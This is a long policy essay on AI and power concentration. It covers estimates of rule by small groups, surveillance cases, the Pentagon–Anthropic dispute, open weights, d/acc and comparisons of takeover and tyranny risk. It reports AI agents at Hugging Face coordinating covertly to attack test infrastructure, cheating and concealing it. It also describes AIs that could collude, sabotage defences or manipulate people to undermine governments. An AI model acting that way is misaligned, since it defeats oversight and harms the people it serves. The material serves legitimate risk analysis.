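AI may strengthen citizens in other ways. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines voters using AI agents to check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's past statements. Few people have the time or expertise to do this now. Hadshar thinks that cheap access to good models could narrow the gap in ability between people, and that AI could help governments find out what citizens want. These benefits depend on citizens trusting their AI assistants, which the same few companies might supply to everyone.

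A ban on superintelligence might not prevent gradual disempowerment, because systems well short of superintelligence could take over most office work. The broader definition in the Sanders–Casar summary, which includes systems that match people, would cover more of these systems. If economic dependence is the problem, spreading the income from AI more widely would address it more directly than a ban, though a hostile government could cut off people who live on state payments.

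### The odds of rule by fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, gives the most specific estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. Alignment makes this danger worse in one respect, because a dictator needs machines that follow orders.

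The overall chance is lower than 23%, because superintelligence may not arrive, and may not be aligned if it does. Someone who thought superintelligence was 80% likely, and alignment 60% likely if it arrived, would get about 11%. They would then have to add the danger from cases where alignment fails.

The estimates are very uncertain. They combine the author's gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. The model can keep these guesses consistent with one another but can't make them accurate. Small changes in the inputs can also change the result a lot. If a route to power needed four steps and each had a 50% chance, the whole route would have about a 6% chance. At 40% per step it would be under 3%, and at 60% it would be 13%. The author gives wide ranges for this reason.

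The definition behind the 23% estimate excludes a future controlled jointly by a ruling party's 200 most senior members, even though everyone else would still live under a tyranny. In this respect, the estimate may be too low for someone who fears tyranny in general.

The comparison between routes is more useful than the total. Heads of government play a part in most of it. nonplus gives the most weight to two possibilities, that an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or that an elected leader teams up with one of the top AI companies. Routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates them lower mainly because a government would probably notice a company on its territory gaining too much power and could stop it.

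Researchers disagree about this ranking. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post announcing the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar says that some people who worry about deliberate power grabs mostly fear the head of an AI laboratory, while others mostly fear a head of state. Hadshar also warns against treating the profile as a consensus view.

If the ranking is roughly right, the danger from a foreign autocracy is a reason for democracies not to halt AI development alone for long. It is a much weaker objection to a treaty that also binds China, and it supports export controls on chips. An autocracy might also lose control of the AI it hoped to rule with. GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* reports that Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks China may be dangerously overconfident about controlling AI.

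The danger of an alliance between an elected leader and a company is an argument against both a single project and a ban that exempts the state, because either would bring the leader and the company closer together and remove competitors who might object. But such an alliance could also arise without a ban. Under present law, a president can offer a company contracts, protection from lawsuits or help with electricity supply, and the company can offer its best model in return. A complete ban would block both this route and the autocratic one for as long as everyone obeyed it.

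The low estimate for companies depends on governments noticing in time, which is an argument for disclosure rules and inspections. But a president who knows more about a company and has more ways to hurt it can more easily turn it into an ally. Having inspectors report to the legislature and the courts as well as the president would reduce this problem.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

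Some evidence already suggests that AI has helped a government hold power. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues studied how Chinese officials used facial recognition. They matched nearly 3 million public procurement contracts by place and date with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database built from news reports. Local governments bought noticeably more facial recognition, and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

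Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder, because officials buy the technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather, which affects how likely protests are but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that favors protests led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than in places that had not. This is decent evidence that the technology suppressed protest, but it is indirect. Areas that bought more cameras may also have hired more police or censored local news more thoroughly, and a database built from news reports would miss protests that censors hid.

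The companies also gained. In the two years after winning a government contract, they produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for private customers. This counts against Caplan's hope that repressive regimes will fall behind freer rivals, because in facial recognition, at least, the state's demand for control helped to pay for innovation.

A ban on frontier AI would have prevented none of this, because facial recognition needs far less computation than a frontier model. The study better supports limits on what police may buy and export controls on surveillance equipment.

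### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

Democracies use similar tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in six countries, following each through ten stages from the first idea to its present state. They looked for safeguards that existed only on paper, and for features that help a government coerce people, avoid accountability, control information, act against opponents in advance or single out minorities.

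They had expected these features to vary widely between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. The two most centralised systems were in autocracies. In Xinjiang, a police platform combines medical, location and communications data to watch the Uyghur minority. Moscow introduced a facial recognition system called Sfera as an easy way to pay for the metro. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them before large holidays, when no new protest had begun.

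In more than 6,000 US cities, the company Flock Safety runs cameras that read number plates. Homeowners' associations and businesses own much of the data and often share it informally with the police, which lets federal agencies get around state laws on its use. Officers have to record why they search the data, but many give reasons too vague for an auditor to check. The system has no central owner whom a court or legislature could easily hold responsible. Spreading technology among many users therefore doesn't always protect people from the state, which can ask those users for help.

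Safeguards also fail when the people who operate a system ignore them. The Israeli military said analysts reviewed each target proposed by Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. Investigative journalists reported that the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was male. They also reported that the system had a 10% error rate.

Amsterdam was the exception. The city tested a system for detecting welfare fraud, found that it was biased and worked worse than the existing method, and shut it down. Officials could do this partly because they had measured its performance before relying on it. Sania and colleagues therefore want governments to set a standard that a system must meet before a trial begins, and to limit how agencies share data and how long they keep it.

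The comparison shows that a government can do serious harm with fairly simple AI. In Xinjiang, people wrote the simple rules that determined whom to detain, and the advanced technology only collected the data. Someone who fears this use of AI has more to gain from limits on the government than on AI developers. But six hand-picked cases can't show how common these problems are. The researchers also looked for features that enable repression without weighing the courts, elections and newspapers that might counteract them, so the comparison doesn't show that number-plate cameras make the United States resemble Xinjiang.

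### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government punished Anthropic, an AI company, for insisting on limits to how the military could use its model, Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. These are close to the uses Ball fears most.

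When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label keeps the company's products out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March 2026, four days after announcing it. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the decision in two courts.

In August, a federal court in California found that one of the two designations broke the law and was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers.

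The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was involved. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal at one agency to answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law applied only if the company meant harm, but the majority disagreed.

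In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials who had served under both parties supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons afterwards, and that the ruling would let any administration punish a company "that falls out of favor". On 18 November, the Trump administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The September ruling stands unless Anthropic gets it overturned.

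The Pentagon has a serious argument that a company able to veto military operations would hold power nobody had given it. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. A supplier that refuses a lawful order is also in a different position from a soldier who refuses an illegal one. But a lawful use can still endanger liberty, because Congress has hardly begun to write rules for surveillance or weapons that rely on AI.

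If a model's refusal can count as a security risk under the ruling, a company that wants government contracts has a reason to build models that refuse less. Such models would weaken the best answer to Ball, which is that AI systems could refuse illegal orders in place of soldiers.

Competition between developers gives only partial protection. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it has many other customers, and the Pentagon could not simply order Anthropic's engineers to comply. But the Pentagon can look for a supplier with fewer objections. A single project would be harder to replace if it refused, but it would depend much more on the government and so would be less likely to refuse.

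The dispute arose without any law restricting frontier AI, so rejecting such laws would not have protected Anthropic. But it is a reason not to let one cabinet member grant and withdraw licences. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work but kept its other customers, whereas a company that lost a licence to build frontier AI could lose its whole business. If courts reviewed the withdrawal of a licence as lightly as the appeals court reviewed Hegseth's decision, a president could threaten any developer that refused a request. Congress could also settle the original dispute by passing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing companies.

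## Whether spreading AI widely is safer

Many opponents of restriction want AI to spread. They would let many companies build frontier models, encourage them to publish open weights, and keep the government's powers small. If AI tends to concentrate power even without a ban, this is the most direct remedy proposed. It works only if AI systems are about as easy to hold in check as people are.

### How wide access is meant to protect people

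Rival developers can expose one another's malpractice, and customers who distrust one company can go to another.

Defenders get the same tools as attackers. A criminal might use a strong model to look for flaws in a hospital's software, but the hospital could use the same model first to find and fix them.

Finally, a plotter would have no single company or office to seize. If a developer built hidden loyalties into a new version of an open-weight model, people could keep running the old one.

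But publishing a model does not spread the computing power needed to run it. Someone with one chip and a company with 100,000 may have the same model, but the company can run far more copies. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that AI companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. That is a loose guess, but even a much smaller difference would let the company dominate any contest decided by how much work the AI does.

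### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has worked out the proposal in the most detail. He calls it d/acc, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. According to the d/acc research group's *Introduction*, he first presented it in a November 2023 blog post answering a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. The manifesto came out of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and Buterin offered d/acc as an alternative.

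Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest. Spreading AI without favouring defence might prevent one group's dictatorship, but someone could still cause a catastrophe, or claim to be protecting people from one and never leave office. The critic of MIRI fears a very similar outcome, but Buterin thinks indiscriminate openness could also produce it.

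He would therefore speed up technologies that protect people no matter who is in charge. His examples include better air filters, quick tests for new viruses, vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions, and software that programmers can mathematically prove secure.

Buterin also accepts some restriction, starting with legal liability for those who use, sell or develop AI that does harm. More unusually, he suggests making the owners of hijacked equipment liable too, which would give every company with a server a strong reason to secure it.

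If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could use them to switch off a critic's computers or to exempt an army. But each body would have a veto over most of the world's AI, and a government that controlled one could threaten to use it.

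The halt would exempt home computers, which is one reason Buterin calls it a stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. The halt would give people time to build defences.

In December 2026 Buterin applied the same reasoning to "Plan C", an idea discussed by Scott Alexander in which safety-minded laboratories would try to get ahead of less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he expects the plan to centralise decisions and create mistrust among the laboratories. He would prefer more people to have stronger defences and access to open-weight models. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he also wants international oversight, so his position differs from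 that of his many allies who want limited government.

### Whether AI is dangerous in the way people are

The critic's first premise was that AI risk resembles the risk from powerful people. An online commenter agreed that AI safety researchers often underrate this view, and thought anyone new to the subject should consider it. But after working through the details, the commenter concluded that an AI takeover and a concentration of human power differ enough that they need to be handled differently.

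Copies of one AI model can share flaws, and so, to some extent, can models from different companies. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Abram Demski points out that even thousands of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. A society with a hundred AI developers might therefore have far fewer than a hundred independent safeguards.

AI systems also act much faster than the institutions that would have to stop them. Anthropic waited more than six months for the appeals court's ruling on the Pentagon's decision, even though the court was reviewing a single document. Human conspirators have to meet, recruit and travel, which gives journalists and prosecutors time to find out, but a group of AI agents could carry out a plot before a court had scheduled a hearing.

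The most disputed difference is whether AI systems would side with one another. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argued in the same comments that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned ones, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Another commenter objected that one of them might do better by siding with people. Three AI systems that split everything equally would get a third each, whereas people could offer one of them 80% to help defeat the other two. Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer so much. Thane Ruthenis added that people could not enforce such a bargain, since the AI could break it as soon as it no longer needed them.

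History gives little guidance here. Rival states have often allied with a weaker party against a stronger one, but the weaker party usually had an army or territory to offer. People would have something to offer AI systems only while those systems still depended on them for chips, electricity and repairs.

MIRI's essay *The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025) goes further and denies that anyone can own a superintelligence. It compares a superintelligence to a bomb that goes off at an unpredictable time and kills its maker along with everyone else. If they are right, spreading the technology does not balance power and only increases the number of people who might set off the bomb.

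The case for spreading AI widely is much stronger if developers learn to make AI obey. The danger from an obedient AI comes from its owner, and dispersing power is a good defence against dangerous owners. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a post prompted by an interview with Buterin, describes how an alignment writer came to take this danger seriously. The writer had assumed that nobody would control very advanced AI and that centralised power was fairly safe, but now doubts both. A democracy in charge of such a system "only needs to fail once", and its new ruler might then hold power forever. Even so, the writer would rather find a trustworthy institution to run the system than give it to everyone.

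Spreading AI therefore helps most if alignment succeeds. Nobody knows whether it will, so evidence about how current systems behave in large groups is valuable.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

Some of that evidence comes from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents between 11 and 13 July 2026, while the company was testing their hacking skills. METR, which investigated afterwards, counted about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

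The agents cooperated in large numbers against the interests of the people running the test, simply because it might help them score well. They had no grievance against Hugging Face and no plan to gain power. The attack lasted only three days, and OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who say they have no special knowledge of AI see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They blame the training and the test. Undetected cheating had earned rewards during training, so the agents learnt to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget in a badly secured environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. The writers compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something breaks. They find no clear evidence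 of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that better training and security would prevent many such incidents. It is less reassuring about spreading AI widely, because with many developers, some will reward cheating by accident and some will secure their systems badly. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. The conditions that the essay treats as unique to a test would therefore be fairly common.

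The incident doesn't show that AI systems from rival companies would cooperate, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. About 500 of them also stayed out of the attack. They may just have been busy with other tasks, but similar agents evidently don't always act together.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worries about the same behaviour in a much more capable model. According to Zvi's summary of his argument, the agents gained full control of the evaluation process, and a company might be unable to recover if a far stronger system did the same. Zvi expects many people to reject this inference from the agents to a stronger system. A model might also have no further use for control once it had secured its score, and the damage would then end.

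### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The case for wide access depends on a slow takeoff, because rivals can balance a leader only if they stay close to it. In the spring of 2026, it was still unclear whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought an acceleration might be starting at Anthropic but said it was "too early to tell".

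METR published better evidence on 5 November, after 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The benchmark scores alone gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

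METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On those central estimates, AI had raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times its earlier rate, and other causes accounted for the rest of the increase.

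In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this very little weight because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. If AI made half of a project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would finish only about 1.8 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing.

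The estimate of a doubling could be too high or too low. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no important bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, although it was not confident and changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

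Outsiders also have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this, writing that revealing what drives the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

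A doubling falls short of a runaway takeoff, and researchers still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant. METR also studied only one company. But the critic's conditions now look less likely to hold than they did. AI is helping to improve AI, and METR has found no sign of strongly diminishing returns so far. The critic's argument also assumes that companies soon sell their improvements to everyone else, but Anthropic was using several unreleased models and keeping its methods secret.

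Christiano now estimates about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and cites the METR findings as one of his reasons. This is one researcher's judgement, and it does not follow from a doubled pace of progress alone. If progress stayed at twice the old rate, the next year would bring roughly as much change as the last one, so his forecast requires the feedback to grow stronger.

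In a discussion beneath MIRI's essay, one critic argued that if takeoff takes several years, developers could use AI systems of roughly human ability to study how misalignment arises, work on alignment and guard against stronger systems. Another commenter guessed that a three-year period like this would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. MIRI's defenders replied that nobody can predict what those years would look like well enough to rely on them.

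### How far open models trail

How much protection open weights can offer depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Two months later, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are now old. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so Amodei's more recent claim that Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind American ones gives a rough idea of the present gap.

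The gap has been wider for hacking. In September 2025 the government testing centre CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and found the largest differences in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. Outsiders cannot compare the newest closed systems with open ones, because Anthropic and OpenAI let only a small group of users access the closed systems' full hacking abilities.

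Comparisons of released models also understate the gap. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR reported. If a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, and open-weight models are six months behind the public one, they are nine months behind the company's best. At twice the old pace of progress, nine months brings as much progress as a year and a half did before.

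Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI kills almost everyone by 2030. He thinks even a six-month lead is probably too much, because defenders with weaker AI might not think of the attack that the stronger AI chose. Davidson replied in the comments that building the factories and robots for a takeover would take years, so defenders who were six months behind would still have time to respond. Kokotajlo could be right about cyberattacks, which need no factories, and Davidson about attempts to take control of the physical economy, which do.

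A short lag between closed and open models also has a drawback, because dangerous abilities soon reach everyone. If a closed model can break into most hospital networks today, an open one will probably be able to do it within a year or so. That short warning helps defenders only if they get the closed model early and repair their systems before the open one arrives.

### If attack is easier than defence

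In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, rejects the idea that good AI systems will beat bad ones because good people outnumber bad ones. He argues that a well-meaning owner might still have a badly behaved AI, and that a minority can win if it strikes first with a weapon that favours the attacker. His main example is an engineered disease, which someone could develop in secret and release all at once, leaving defenders to find a treatment while people were dying. Armies rarely use such weapons because they could infect their own side, but an AI could not be infected.

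In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) answers that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Immediate tests, with infected people staying at home, could cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this reduction would bring the number to one or below, and the disease would stop spreading.

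Buterin's estimate leaves little margin. If each measure worked only three-quarters as well as he hopes, the factors would be 3, 2.25 and about 1.1, for a total reduction of less than eightfold, and measles would still spread. A designed disease might also be worse than measles, or might spread through food or water. But Buterin does not need a perfect defence, because a good chance of failure might deter an AI that already held a powerful position and would risk losing it in a failed attack.

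He is more confident about computer security. At present a defender has to find every flaw, while an attacker needs to find only one. But if everyone had good AI tools for finding flaws, developers could run them before releasing software, and attackers would have little left to find. This depends on defenders using the tools. Old machines in hospitals and power stations often go years without security fixes, and the danger is greatest before those fixes are made.

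Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that defences will arrive in time. Some people have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and in the comments on Kokotajlo's post he asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of their delusions. Defensive tools often benefit the public without earning their makers much money. Buterin partly concedes the point, since he puts a lot of effort into new ways to fund such work.

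A misaligned AI might also sabotage the defences it was asked to build. Kokotajlo expects it could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Davidson suggests having human experts draw up their own list of the 50 most promising projects and check it for good ideas the AI left out. Kokotajlo replies that a company's staff would never agree on whether an omission was sabotage. An independent developer with a different AI could provide a second list, which is a fairly good argument for having more than one developer.

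Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that hostility to open-source AI can be dangerous and that nobody should rely on a single dominant AI. He objects mainly to Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over catching attackers. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible, and there may be no protection at all against some AI dangers.

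Where that is true, wide access fails to keep people safe, because the careful majority cannot protect itself and the outcome depends on whoever is most reckless. Suppose four developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and a fifth has a 10% chance. The total risk is about 10.4%, nearly all of it from the fifth, so making the other four more careful would hardly change it.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

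By the same arithmetic, the risk of disaster rises with the number of holders. If each of n holders of a dangerous system independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster over some period, the chance that none of them causes one is 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Holders | 1% risk each | 0.1% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
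| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |

Open weights can create far more than a hundred holders. If each of 10,000 holders had even a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. The average risk might be much lower than 0.01%, since most people who download a model would never come close to causing a disaster, but the publisher cannot choose who downloads it.

The holders' risks are not really independent. If a hundred companies all used the same model and its one hidden flaw had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would stay near 1%. This makes the table too pessimistic, but it also undermines the case for wide access, because the flaw would appear in every copy at once, leaving no sound system to oppose the faulty ones. If the risks were independent, a failure somewhere would be more likely, but the other systems might be able to contain it. Defence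 therefore works best with systems that differ from one another, which a hundred copies of one open model would not provide.

Holders can also raise or lower one another's risk. If they race, each may skip tests, and the 1% might become 2%, but it might fall if they share safety methods and expose one another's faults. Defences can lower it too, but for a hundred holders to be as safe as five at 1% each, defences would have to cut the risk per holder to about 0.05%, a twentyfold improvement. Buterin's proposal needs gains of roughly that size. Cybersecurity might achieve them if he is right about flaw-finding tools, but it is hard to see how defences against engineered diseases could do so soon.

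The table also leaves out the risk of tyranny, which spreading AI is meant to reduce. Suppose a single holder had a 10% chance of using AI to seize lasting power, and having five competing holders reduced that to 2%. The risk of an accident would rise from 1% to 4.9%, but the chance of at least one of the two disasters would fall from 10.9% to 6.8%. A hundred holders would be far more dangerous at these rates, even if that removed the risk of tyranny completely. The inputs are invented, but the pattern is fairly robust. Most of the protection against a monopoly comes from the first few competitors, while the risk of an accident keeps growing with every new one.

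That favours several developers over both a single project and unrestricted publication of the most dangerous models. Bengio prefers something similar. He expects the cost of training to leave only a few organisations at the frontier, so he would require them to share control with outside groups, publish what their systems can do, and let trusted researchers inspect the code without taking copies. He thinks publishing models that cannot yet do catastrophic harm may well do more good than damage, because it lets academics study safety. He wants elected governments, not company executives, to decide when a model has become too dangerous to publish.

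## How safe from abuse a restriction would have to be

Any restriction strong enough to stop dangerous AI gives somebody power that they could abuse. People might reasonably accept that risk if the alternative were worse, so how safe a restriction has to be depends on how likely tyranny and AI takeover each are without it. Two published guesses allow a rough comparison. One is a gut-feeling estimate in Forethought's newsletter of a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future if superintelligence arrives and alignment succeeds. The other is Paul Christiano's estimate of the chance that AI takes over.

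### Christiano's coin flip

Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. From 9 to 11 November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, speaking only for himself. In the first, which he and Wiblin published as a transcript, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and even a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He thinks the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

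He argues that developers train AI agents by rewarding high scores, and that agents increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches an agent to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted almost as they would in a takeover attempt, except that they did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

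He also expects AI research to speed up sharply once AI automates it. As an example of fast progress, he said mathematics advanced more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. He also cited a test made of freelance jobs that take a person about 10 hours, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). AI systems did under 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and now do about 40%. Alignment might not keep up with that pace. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

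Christiano's coin-flip estimate does not come from a mathematical model, and he calls any such number a subjective opinion. The estimate also assumes that developers go at full speed, which he does not expect. In September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, all things considered. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that by mid-November Christiano thought the figure for the next year was nearer 10% than 1%. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reads the coin flip as a three-year figure, though the lecture gives no time frame for it.

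### One scale for both dangers

If AI takes over in 50% of possible futures, and a small group gains control in 23% of the rest, the chance of one disaster or the other is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.23, or 61.5%.

Suppose a restriction cuts the risk of AI takeover to 20% but raises the chance of rule by a small group, if AI doesn't take over, from 23% to 40%. The 20% and 40% are invented. The total risk falls from 61.5% to 52% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), so the restriction is worth having. The overall chance of rule by a small group still nearly triples, from 11.5% to 32%, partly because people stay in charge of AI in more of the possible futures. The restriction would stop being worthwhile only if it raised the 23% figure above about 52%.

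The result depends heavily on the initial takeover risk. In each row of the table, the restriction cuts that risk by the same proportion. In the last column, tyranny counts as half as bad as a takeover.

| Takeover risk without and with the restriction | Total risk without it | Total risk with it, if the second figure rises to 40% | Break-even for the second figure | Break-even if tyranny is half as bad |
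|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 61.5% | 52% | 52% | 89% |
| 15% and 6% | 35% | 44% | 30% | 40% |
| 5% and 2% | 27% | 41% | 25% | 28% |

Someone who starts at 50% could accept a restriction that more than doubled the second figure, but someone who starts at 5% could accept only a rise from 23% to 25%, which leaves almost no room for abuse. The middle row uses Christiano's three-year figure from September. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 23%, because it doesn't assume that superintelligence arrives, but it is closer than 50% to what he expects.

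How bad someone considers tyranny compared with a takeover matters most if they think a takeover is likely. If a takeover meant extinction and tyranny were only half as bad as that, almost any restriction that worked would pass in the first row. But some people fear a permanent dictatorship more than extinction. If tyranny were twice as bad as extinction, the break-even in the first row would fall to 33%, and the restriction in the example would fail.

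The table assumes that superintelligence still arrives. A ban that prevented it would make the 23% irrelevant, because that figure applies only to futures with superintelligence. The main danger left would be that the enforcers, or people using weaker AI, became tyrants. Someone who starts at 50% should accept such a ban if the chance of that tyranny is below 61.5%, and someone who starts at 5% should accept it below 27%. A 24% chance, the result of four steps at 70% each, is well below the first threshold and just below the second.

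A ban might also fail. If failure left the world with the same risks as having no ban, these limits would stay the same. But failure could be worse than having no ban, because a secret developer would have no competitors and few critics. If a ban had a 30% chance of failing, and failure brought an 80% chance of disaster, the first limit would drop from 61.5% to about 54%.

These calculations leave out the medicines and wealth that people would lose by waiting, as well as smaller abuses, such as the treatment of Oppenheimer, which are much more likely than tyranny. They are also based on the assumption that a restriction makes tyranny more likely, although some restrictions, such as audits that look for hidden loyalties, could reduce both dangers.

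### Acting before an emergency

A government could try to avoid the trade-off by waiting until AI looked dangerous and then shutting it down. In later lectures, Christiano explains why this might not work. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), a capable AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. It could also spread confusion, so that an ordinary person could not tell whether AI was causing the trouble or a government was abusing its power. He also thinks AI would have advantages in hacking, controlling drones and robots, and designing weapons.

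There may also be little time. Christiano describes a scenario in which AI goes from having fairly moderate effects to being superhuman within a few months. Companies keep going because they expect someone else to build the technology if they don't. If an adversary already had it, the United States would have to choose between continuing work it considered dangerous and stopping alone.

Theft makes that choice more likely. According to Constantin, Christiano claims that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and had enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He thinks fixing the companies' security would take months at least, and possibly 6 to 12. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, and more generally would slow AI development until people have the means to slow it later.

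The confusion he describes should also worry people who fear tyranny. During such a crisis, a leader could accuse any opponent of serving the AI, and the opponent would struggle to disprove it. A leader could also invent the crisis. A law passed beforehand could specify what evidence is needed to declare an AI emergency, who may declare it and who has to confirm it. That would speed up a shutdown in a real emergency and make an invented one easier to expose.

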